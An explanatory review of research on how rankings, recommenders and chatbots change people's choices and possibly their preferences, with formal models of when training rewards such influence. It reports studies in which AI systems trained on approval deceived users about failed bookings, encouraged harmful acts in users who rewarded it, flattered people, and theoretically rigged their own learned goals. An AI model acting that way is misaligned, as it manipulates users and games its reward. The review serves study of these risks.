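*Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice* (Human and Jones, 2024) used a simulated online shop with 432 made-up pairs of headphones to isolate the effect of presentation. The 8,009 visitors were UK adults who owned headphones. They first said which features they wanted, how important each one was and how much they would pay, and Human and Jones used the answers to score every product for every visitor. Each visitor then browsed one of eight randomly assigned versions of the shop and picked a pair without spending real money. Between them, the versions used four ways of ordering the products.

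| Order of the products | Picked the highest-scoring pair | Picked from the top 20% by score | Average spend, compared with the price of the highest-scoring pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match first | 19.3% | 44% | £3.41 more |
| Dearer products first, still roughly matching | 6.6% | 28% | £7.96 more |
| Random | 2.6% | 7% | £15.60 less |
| By household income, ignoring stated preferences | 1.5% | 5% | £17.17 more |

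All 432 products were available in every version, so these are large effects for a change of order. The £17.17 figure is harder to interpret because the shop let visitors in that group spend any amount but capped everyone else's spending at 5% above their stated maximum.

Part of the effect probably comes from which products people saw. The shop showed 15 products per page, so a random order put a visitor's best match on the first page only about 3.5% of the time. Half of the visitors who got the random order picked something from the first ten places, and for anyone who looked no further, the order in effect determined which products they chose from.

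Human and Jones found much smaller effects from marking some products as sponsored or as the shop's own choice, adding a sort button, and explaining the ranking. None of these significantly changed how well purchases matched people's stated preferences, or how much people spent. The sponsored label did put some people off. When three products carried it, 30% of people picked one of them, compared with 38% who picked from the same three positions when there was no label.

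The trial shows that choices changed, but it is less certain that they got worse, because Human and Jones judged them by the same score they had used to put the best match first. To check, they showed people the highest-scoring pair afterwards. Of those who had passed it over, 66% in the random group would have switched to it, against 48% in the groups that saw their best match first. So the random order did seem to keep many people from something they would have preferred. But across the whole trial, 43% of those who had passed it over would not switch, and depending on the group, between 30% and 43% said they had changed their minds about what they wanted. They may have learned from browsing, or the shop may have influenced them, and the trial cannot separate the two.

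### Noticing a film and expecting to like it

A recommendation can make someone aware of a film and can also make them expect to enjoy it. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, 2026) separated these effects in a field experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not show them. The experiment ran for six months in 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 users. The detailed figures come from an earlier version of the paper (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, 2022).

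For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly divided them into three sets of 250. The site recommended films only from the first set. It asked users about films from the second set in a survey that showed just the title and poster, so that they noticed these films without getting the site's opinion of them. It neither recommended nor asked about films in the third set, and users watched about 1.2% of them. Including a film in the survey raised that share by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it raised the share by 1.8 points.

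The survey also asked users how much they expected to like each film and how sure they were. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. It also made them much more likely to open the film's page and read about it, while the survey alone did not. Aridor and colleagues conclude that recommendations influence users more by giving them information than by drawing their attention to a film, particularly when users are less experienced.

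Recommended films also got the best place on the site, in the top row of the home page, while films in the survey were only listed in a questionnaire. Placement therefore explains some of the difference between 0.2 and 1.8 points. The measured beliefs are good evidence that information caused part of the difference, but they do not show how much.

Watching a film also made users surer whether they would like similar films, which could easily look like a change of taste. Suppose the site recommends a comedy to someone who has rarely watched any. They enjoy it, get a better idea of which other comedies they would enjoy, and watch three more. Their viewing record suggests a growing taste for comedy, although they have only discovered something they would have liked all along.

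*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025) reports a large, preregistered online experiment on product ratings. Ratings made people better off when everyone agreed on which product was best, because the ratings pointed them to it. When tastes differed, ratings did not help, because a high average is a poor guide to what suits a particular person. Filtered ratings and personal recommendations did help in that case.

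Some advice goes further and tells people how much a feature should matter to them. *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019) reports a randomised trial of software that advised people on prescription drug insurance. The trial found that the software affected choices both by helping people learn about a plan's features and by helping them learn how to value those features. The second effect is close to a change in preferences, a concern the paper raises, but it need not be one. Someone who realises that a plan with a low monthly premium will cost them more over the year still wants to pay less.

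Bundorf and colleagues also found that the people whose choices the advice would have changed most were less likely to ask for it. A study of volunteers would therefore underestimate how much the software would change people's choices if an insurer showed everyone its advice.

### Predicted ratings and reported enjoyment

Many sites display a predicted rating, such as four stars out of five, and later ask the user to rate the same item. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, showed that seeing the prediction shifts the user's rating towards it. In one of their experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a television comedy and rated it out of five. Some first saw a rating of either 1.5 or 4.5, which the researchers had chosen but presented as a recommender system's prediction for them.

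People who saw the high number before watching the episode rated the episode 3.48 on average, compared with 2.78 for those who saw the low number and 3.22 for those who saw no number. When people were told the system was an early test version, the gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant, so people were not just repeating the number they had seen.

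The number most likely influenced people while they were deciding on a rating, rather than changing how much they enjoyed the episode. The researchers showed some people the number after the episode had ended, when it was too late to affect the viewing. The gap for this group was 0.55, which is not significantly different from the 0.70 for people who saw the number first. A change in what people report tells us little about whether they would want to watch the next episode.

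A system that learns from ratings can also influence them by showing people its predictions. In another of the experiments, 61 people rated jokes while seeing predicted ratings that the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 1.5 stars. On average, each star added to a prediction added 0.35 stars to the rating. If the effect were the same for films, a viewer who would otherwise give a film three stars would give it 3.35 after seeing a prediction of four. The site would then record an error of 0.65 stars, although its real error was a full star.

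The effect may extend beyond ratings. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, the summary of a talk on this line of research, reports that displayed recommendations affect how much people are willing to pay. This is less easily explained by loose use of the star scale than a change in ratings is, although people may pay more simply because they take the recommendation as a sign of quality.

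The bias seems to come from displaying predicted ratings. In three later laboratory experiments, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2021) found that lists of top recommendations without any numbers had no discernible effect on people's ratings (*Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings*). The bias returned when they added predicted ratings to the lists. A site can thus avoid much of the problem by not displaying them. Correcting users' ratings afterwards is much harder. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes an attempt to do so by algorithm as "very problematic", most likely because the size of the bias varies between users and items.

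### Conversations that change opinions

Chatbots can influence people with arguments, and researchers have tracked these effects for longer than most other effects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. In the first, the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

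The AI moved people about 13 points further towards its position than the control chat did. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them, managed about 8 points. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

Someone's opinion of a policy depends on what they value and on what they think the policy will do. Hackenburg and colleagues' evidence suggests that persuasion mostly changes what people think the policy will do. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. People could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. A system that learned from their new opinions would therefore treat some false beliefs as preferences.

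Most of the change faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the same positions. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study that is not directly comparable, found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

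A remaining effect of 1.9 points is small for one person, but it came from a single conversation. We can't tell from these studies whether daily conversations would each add 1.9 points or soon stop having any effect.

In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. When the same people faced a new donation decision about four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect of either conversation, so there is no sign that the conversations made anyone more generous beyond that first decision.

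*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which AI had sizable effects on people's political behaviour as well as their attitudes. But Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier findings that the two effects can be uncorrelated, so an experiment that measures only opinions does not reliably predict what people will do.

### Wanting to talk to an AI

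Talking to a chatbot may also change how much people want to talk to chatbots. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with a final sample of 944. Each person recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would pick an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

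Before the five-minute chat, 69.6% of people in one experiment and 63.2% in the other had already picked the AI. Most of the gap afterward seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and then moved away from AI, rather than from people who came to like AI by talking to it. The comparison is rough because the first question was about an experience people had just recalled and the second was about a future one.

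Changed beliefs explain much of this. People found the stranger far less judgmental than they had expected, and those who got the AI found it more supportive than expected. Learning this about a partner can change people's next choice without changing what they want from a conversation.

Shi and colleagues also found that people rated the AI above the human stranger only if they had asked for an AI. A language model scored the AI's replies to these people as no more empathetic than its replies to everyone else. A company that collects ratings only from people who chose its chatbot will therefore overestimate how highly others would rate it.

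A longer trial, run with OpenAI, followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, they asked participants whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal matters, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. Shi and colleagues report a shift towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Since every group used the chatbot, comparing the groups can show the effect of the topic but not the effect of using a chatbot at all. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports on loneliness and dependence in the same trial, so it is not separate evidence.

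*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring a change in what people want. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly and eager for a relationship. One group of 2,028 UK adults talked to one of these versions every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a final survey a month later.

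The study draws on psychology that distinguishes liking something from wanting more of it, because a person can want something more without liking it more, as happens in addiction. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Meanwhile, people became sadder each week about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the friendlier versions. Those versions also increased people's intentions to seek AI companionship in future. People felt less understood as the weeks went on, and four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

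This is hard to explain as people discovering that they enjoy talking to an AI, because they were enjoying the friendlier versions less. But it is weaker evidence than it might seem, because an intention in a survey is not a choice, and most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it.

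### Measuring a lasting change in what people want

To find out whether a film site gives its viewers a taste for comedy, researchers would have to compare how viewers' preferences develop on the site with how they would have developed under a baseline, such as a site that offers both kinds of film equally. The difference is the site's influence. Surveying viewers before and after they use the site would not be enough, because tastes also change for reasons unrelated to it.

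The researchers could randomly assign viewers to the usual site or the baseline site for several months, then give everyone the same test away from both sites. Each viewer would watch ten minutes of a documentary and ten minutes of a comedy, so that both groups knew the options equally well, and then pick one to finish. The researchers would randomise which film came first and repeat the test with many pairs of films.

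Suppose 73% of viewers from the baseline site pick the documentary, compared with 62% of viewers from the usual site. Under the logit rule, the usual site reduced the documentary's advantage from 1 to 0.5. To see whether the change lasts, the researchers would give both groups the same site and test them again six months later. If the gap has closed, the first result reflected a habit or a mood. If the gap is still there, the usual site changed what people want for at least that long.

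Earlier studies have used parts of this design. Aridor and colleagues measured beliefs separately from choices, Kirk and colleagues continued the exposure for a month and included a comparison group, and Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants after most of a year. Combining these parts in one study is expensive, mainly because detecting small effects requires large samples. If each person makes one choice and about half pick each option, an experiment needs roughly 230 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13 percentage points. To detect a difference of 2 points, it needs about 9,800 per group, plus extra recruits to allow for people who drop out before the final test.

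Comparison groups that have not used these systems are also getting harder to find. A third of the people in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before it began. On a commercial site, only the company can assign users to a different recommender for months, and it has little reason to do so if the baseline version earns less.

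Even this test depends on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It assumes that people really want what they pick after sampling both films in random order. But someone who has watched comedies every night for months might pick one out of habit and wish they hadn't. The researchers could ask them the next day whether they were glad of the choice, but the site may have influenced that answer too.

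## When does training reward a system for changing preferences?

The viewer whose taste for comedy rose by 1.5 got an average value of 1.31 per session, measured by their new tastes, compared with 0.73 before anything changed. So a system trained to maximise viewers' satisfaction can sometimes raise its score by changing what satisfies them, even if nobody designed it to do that. Whether this raises the score depends mainly on whether satisfaction is measured by the viewer's preferences before or after the change, and on how far into the future rewards count in training.

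### Preferences that actions can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function. Training looks for the policy that earns the most reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

Carroll and colleagues let the actions change the person as well as the world. In their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, the probabilities take the form

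$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the system's action and $\theta_t$ is the person's cognitive state. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which contains the scores the person would give while in that state. The same action can score well under one $\theta$ and badly under another, so training has nothing definite to maximise until somebody decides which $\theta$ counts.

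Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a baseline in which the system does nothing at every step. Let $\xi^\theta$ be the path that the person's cognitive state takes over time, $\pi$ the system's policy and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ the policy of inaction. The system influences the person if

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

A policy influences the person if it makes some paths their preferences could take more or less likely than if the system did nothing. A way of scoring creates an incentive for influence if every policy that achieves the highest score influences the person. If even one of those policies does not, there is no incentive in this sense.

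The definition covers welcome and unwelcome influence, including side effects. Suppose training rewards a system for something unrelated to people's tastes, and the best way to achieve it happens to change those tastes. Earlier work on incentives would call this an accident, because the change in tastes is not what earns the reward. Carroll and colleagues count it, since people's tastes change either way.

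Inaction is less clearly defined for a system that must always show something. In an example about a news site, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, because a site that ranks articles by upvotes would probably show it. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The original Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at +10. The converted Bob rates being shown them at +100 and being left alone at −100.

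Suppose the score at each step uses the preferences Bob has at that step. The total over a horizon of $H$ steps is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The first conspiracy theory earns -100 points, because the original Bob scores it, and each later one earns 100. Over $H$ steps, showing one at every step therefore earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$, while doing nothing earns $10H$. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 versus 0), but showing conspiracy theories earns more over three (100 versus 30), and its lead grows by 90 with every further step.

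Replacing $\theta_t$ in the formula with Bob's initial state $\theta_0$, or with his final state $\theta_H$, gives very different results.

| Preferences that do the scoring | Influence at all three steps | Do nothing for three steps | When influence pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, at each step | +100 | +30 | From three steps on |
| Initial | −300 | +30 | Never |
| Final | +300 | +30 | Even over one step |

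Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come closest to the first row, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of its answers is more like the third row, since people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. Carroll and colleagues suggest this as one way to understand why chatbots flatter and mislead people. The second row fits a developer who learns someone's reward function once and then trains a system to maximise it over long conversations.

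A defender of scoring by current preferences could say that converting Bob is right if the numbers are accurate. Carroll and colleagues reply that the sum relies on two contested assumptions: that a person's welfare adds up over time, and that 100 points from one version of Bob count the same as 100 points from the other.

Someone who shares this unease might try changing the scores instead. If the original Bob would hate to spend years as a conspiracy theorist, perhaps his −100 should become more negative as the horizon lengthens. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and each would keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's.

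Carroll and colleagues tell a second story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100, but once she has energy she scores it at +100. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. But many people who object to what happens to Bob would be more sympathetic to the trainer, although some would call it paternalistic.

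### The reluctant poet

Scoring by initial preferences protects Bob only if the developer learns his preferences before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he already is one, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he later loses interest, to convert him back even if he doesn't want that. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning his preferences again every few months may not help, because the converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned its goal from a patient's first session could keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

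Scoring by initial preferences can also push someone away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does not pursue it, though an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score it at −10 per step. A system that maximises the score under his initial preferences makes him a poet anyway and keeps him one. His dissatisfaction never lowers the system's score, because the system still judges every step by the preferences he had before he became a poet.

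Scoring by current preferences gives a better answer here, which is to leave him alone. Under scoring by final preferences, the best policy is stranger. The system pushes him to write until the last step and then stops, so that by the end he has recovered his old ambition and approves of the years he spent writing.

Carroll and colleagues compare five other ways of scoring, including one that holds preferences to their baseline path and one that requires every version of the person to agree. They find that each either can still reward unwelcome influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the best policy.

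### Long horizons and short ones

Bob's case depends on the horizon because influence has a cost at the start and a benefit later. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for scoring by current preferences. Their theorem covers a person with two possible cognitive states, the original $\theta_0$ and a changed one $\theta_1$, in a finite world without chance events where the change is permanent. Let $\bar{r}(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns in the long run, starting from state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some positive number $\epsilon$,

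$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', \theta_1) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_0} \bar{r}(\pi', s_0, \theta_0) > \epsilon$$

$s_0$ is the starting state, $s'$ is the state just after the change, and $\Pi_0$ is the set of policies that never cause the change. The condition means that the changed person can give more reward per step than the original person ever could. If it holds and the horizon is long enough, then by the theorem every optimal policy changes the person.

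This is because causing the change takes a fixed number of steps, so the reward lost along the way is limited, while the reward gained afterward keeps growing. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he reverts when the system stops, but the same arithmetic applies to him. Even if the original Bob scored the first conspiracy theory at −10,000 instead of −100, influencing him would still yield more total reward over 113 or more steps, which is less than four months if he uses the system daily.

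A short horizon can also be the problem, as in another of Carroll and colleagues' examples. A news site can show a reader ordinary news or clickbait, which gets more engagement at first but makes the reader lose trust in the site. Suppose ordinary news earns 2 points, clickbait earns 3, and whatever comes after clickbait earns nothing because the reader is annoyed. A system that looks one step ahead picks clickbait whenever the reader trusts the site, and averages 1.5 points per step. A system that looks two steps ahead picks ordinary news, because two steps of ordinary news earn 4 points, while clickbait and whatever comes after it earn 3. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

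With a longer horizon, the score includes delayed harm, provided that people eventually react to the harm by clicking less or leaving. But training can then also find plans that need more steps and more time to raise the score. Carroll and colleagues point out that if a site lengthened the horizon to get rid of clickbait, its system might learn to make users addicted instead.

There also isn't always a single horizon length above or below which influence earns more than doing nothing. In one of their constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Influence earns more in total if the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps, but not if it is shorter or longer.

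A short horizon therefore rules out influence that takes more steps than the horizon allows, and removes the reward for influence whose benefits come only after the horizon. It also rules out useful things that take time, such as teaching someone a difficult subject. It doesn't prevent influence that works immediately, such as clickbait. And if the reward is calculated from Bob's final preferences, even a system that looks only one step ahead will convert him.

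### Systems that look further ahead than intended

All of this describes the best policy under a given score, which training may not find. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were not there. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own data, as when a system that predicts clicks makes its users easier to predict. Developers can try to hide the incentive to cause such changes by making the system myopic, which means training it on immediate reward alone.

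Krueger and colleagues used a game to test whether this works. In each round, a program chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in that round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A myopic learner should always defect, so frequent cooperation is a sign that the program has learned to pursue the delayed reward.

Simple myopic learners defected as expected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. Each one still learned only from immediate reward, but those that had recently cooperated were earning more at the time of copying, so they were more likely to be copied.

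Q-learning, a standard algorithm, sometimes failed even without copying. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its previous action, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher anyway. It therefore overestimated the value of cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommender predicts what users will click. They assumed that users become more interested in the topic of the article in the top position, and that they return more often the more that article interests them. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way had changed users more than equally accurate ones trained normally.

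Some change was inevitable because the simulation assumed it, but the experiment showed that a different training method can increase the change even when the reward stays the same. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier actions. This nearly eliminated the problem in the game but did not work well on the simulated news site.

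### Language models trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar test on language models. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta, to get thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by other language models. At the start, it almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, it began encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users approved. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that their bookings had gone through, since the users could not see the error.

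Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and gave such encouragement only to them. The trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When Williams and colleagues had another model filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

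Most of this training rewarded the model for exploiting weaknesses that the users already had. The set-up closest to Bob's involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation, so the model gained by encouraging them early. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users tried the harmful thing. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic for users in general, but they argue from the 2% result that a model could find the few people who do respond this way.

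Williams and colleagues mostly trained with horizons of one or two steps. When they tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. This does not contradict Carroll and colleagues' theorem, which is about the best policy, not whether a particular training method will find it. Better methods might find it more reliably.

### Approval in deployed chatbots

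Companies have also trained chatbots on approval from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta, whose chatbot lets people mark an answer with a heart, called a Love reaction. The researchers trained a model to predict which answers would get a heart, then combined its predictions with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train the chatbot.

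One experiment randomly assigned users to one of three versions of a chatbot. Giving predicted Love reactions (hearts) a small weight in training raised the rate of actual ones by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The most visible difference was a more positive and bubbly tone. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, though helpfulness fell only slightly with the smaller weight. Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and when training pushed too hard for hearts, the chatbot started adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

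OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

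Before its release, the GPT-4o update did well in tests with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time.

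The Meta experiment is better evidence about the effect of training on approval, because the versions differed only in the weight on hearts, whereas OpenAI made several changes at once. In both cases the deployed system's behaviour changed, but neither case shows that users came to want different things.

### Where flattery comes from

*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models to serve people's well-being, describes flattery as a predictable result of training on labels that reward affirmation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The study used three tests to measure sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, in three families of open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. Preference training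 raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

Some of the disagreement arises because the tests count different things as flattery. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models. They found that models already deferred to a claim in the question after the first stage of training, which teaches them to predict text. Dropping a correct answer when a user simply objects mostly appeared later, in the training that turns models into assistants. Yang and colleagues used a series of rebuttals that included arguments and citations, and found that models gave up more correct answers after the first stage than at the end of training.

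The preference data favour agreement only slightly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human judgments. In the collection with the strongest tendency, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the weakest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. People often preferred agreement where it was appropriate, such as when the user was right. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question had a clearer effect, raising the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training.

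These results do not rule out the incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe. The three model families learned from fixed collections of comparisons, whereas Meta and OpenAI used reactions from people using the chatbot for their own purposes. The results do show that a model's flattery is not, by itself, evidence that training on approval caused it.

It also matters whether people who enjoy flattery now will regret it later. If so, flattery resembles clickbait, and a developer could reduce it by scoring the chatbot over a longer period. If flattery instead makes them want more, their case is closer to Bob's, and a longer period would strengthen the incentive to flatter.

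*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied real conversations with chatbots. Those that could distort a user's view of reality, value judgments or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Where the distortion seemed to have actually happened, the share was well below average for value judgments and actions, but still above average for views of reality. Some users whom a chatbot had misled were therefore still giving it good ratings, and a developer who relied on those ratings would count the conversations as successes.

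## Can the learner be kept from steering what it learns?

Scoring Bob by his current preferences rewards a system for converting him, and a shorter horizon removes that reward only in some cases. A developer could instead change how the system learns its goal, so that nothing it does pushes the goal towards one that is easier to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out what this requires of a system that learns a reward function while pursuing it, as a recommender does when it learns from each day's clicks.

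### Which parent to ask

The main example is a child choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. Succeeding as a banker is easier, so the banker goal $R_B$ gives a reward of 10 and the doctor goal $R_D$ gives a reward of 1.

A learning process $\rho$ is a rule that gives each possible goal $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ after a history $h$, the complete record of what the learner has done and observed. The learner starts with a prior $\xi$, which assigns a probability to each environment $\mu$ it might be in. Here there are four environments, one for each pair of answers that the mother and father would give.

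The process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ links environments to goals in such a way that, for every goal and every history,

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

On the right-hand side, the history is only evidence about the environment, and the environment determines the goal. The learner's actions can affect how soon it learns the goal, but not what the goal is.

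A process is unriggable if it meets a weaker condition, that actions don't change the goal on average. Let $e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$ be the average of the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities after $h$. Then for every partial history $h_m$, the expected final average

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. If it differs between policies, the process is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The child follows the same rule throughout the table below, and only the prior changes.

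| What the child believes about the parents | Goal after asking the mother | Goal after asking the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and both answers are equally likely | Even odds | Even odds, and always the mother's answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Even odds | Even odds, but perhaps not the mother's answer | Unriggable but influenceable |
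| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

When the parents answer independently, the child can't change the odds by choosing whom to ask. But if the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the choice of parent still decides the career. An uninfluenceable process would have to assign a single goal to that environment. No such process exists, because the goal would have to be banker under the rule for the mother's answer and doctor under the rule for the father's.

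A video site is in a similar position if it can choose when to ask viewers what they like. If viewers answer differently after a week of comedies than after a week of documentaries, and the site can predict the difference, its learning process is riggable.

### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In Armstrong and colleagues' chess example, a coin decides which side the system plays. Its goal is for white to win if it plays white, and for black to win if it plays black. Before the coin lands, the system can swap the two goals without swapping the sides. Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not the system does this, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the system's goal is always for its opponent to win, and losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. A system that maximises expected reward will therefore make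 the swap.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a larger set of possible environments if necessary, that has the same average goal after every history and so makes the same behaviour optimal. But the new process can assign strange goals. For the child whose parents answer independently, it assigns the goal $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ to the environment where both parents say banker, which penalises the child for succeeding as a doctor. A process can therefore be uninfluenceable without linking the right facts to the right goals.

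### Paying for an easier goal

A riggable process can lead a system to do something that is worse by every goal it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother loses 1 point whichever goal the child learns. The child would earn 10 − 1 = 9 points by asking the mother and learning the banker goal, but only 1 point by asking the father and learning the doctor goal, so it asks the mother to end up with the higher-scoring goal. Yet asking the mother earns 1 point less than asking the father under either goal (9 instead of 10 under the banker goal, and 0 instead of 1 under the doctor goal).

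Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does it. Under a riggable process, the best policy may not do it with the original goals, but it's always possible to replace those goals with others, while keeping the structure of the process, so that it does.

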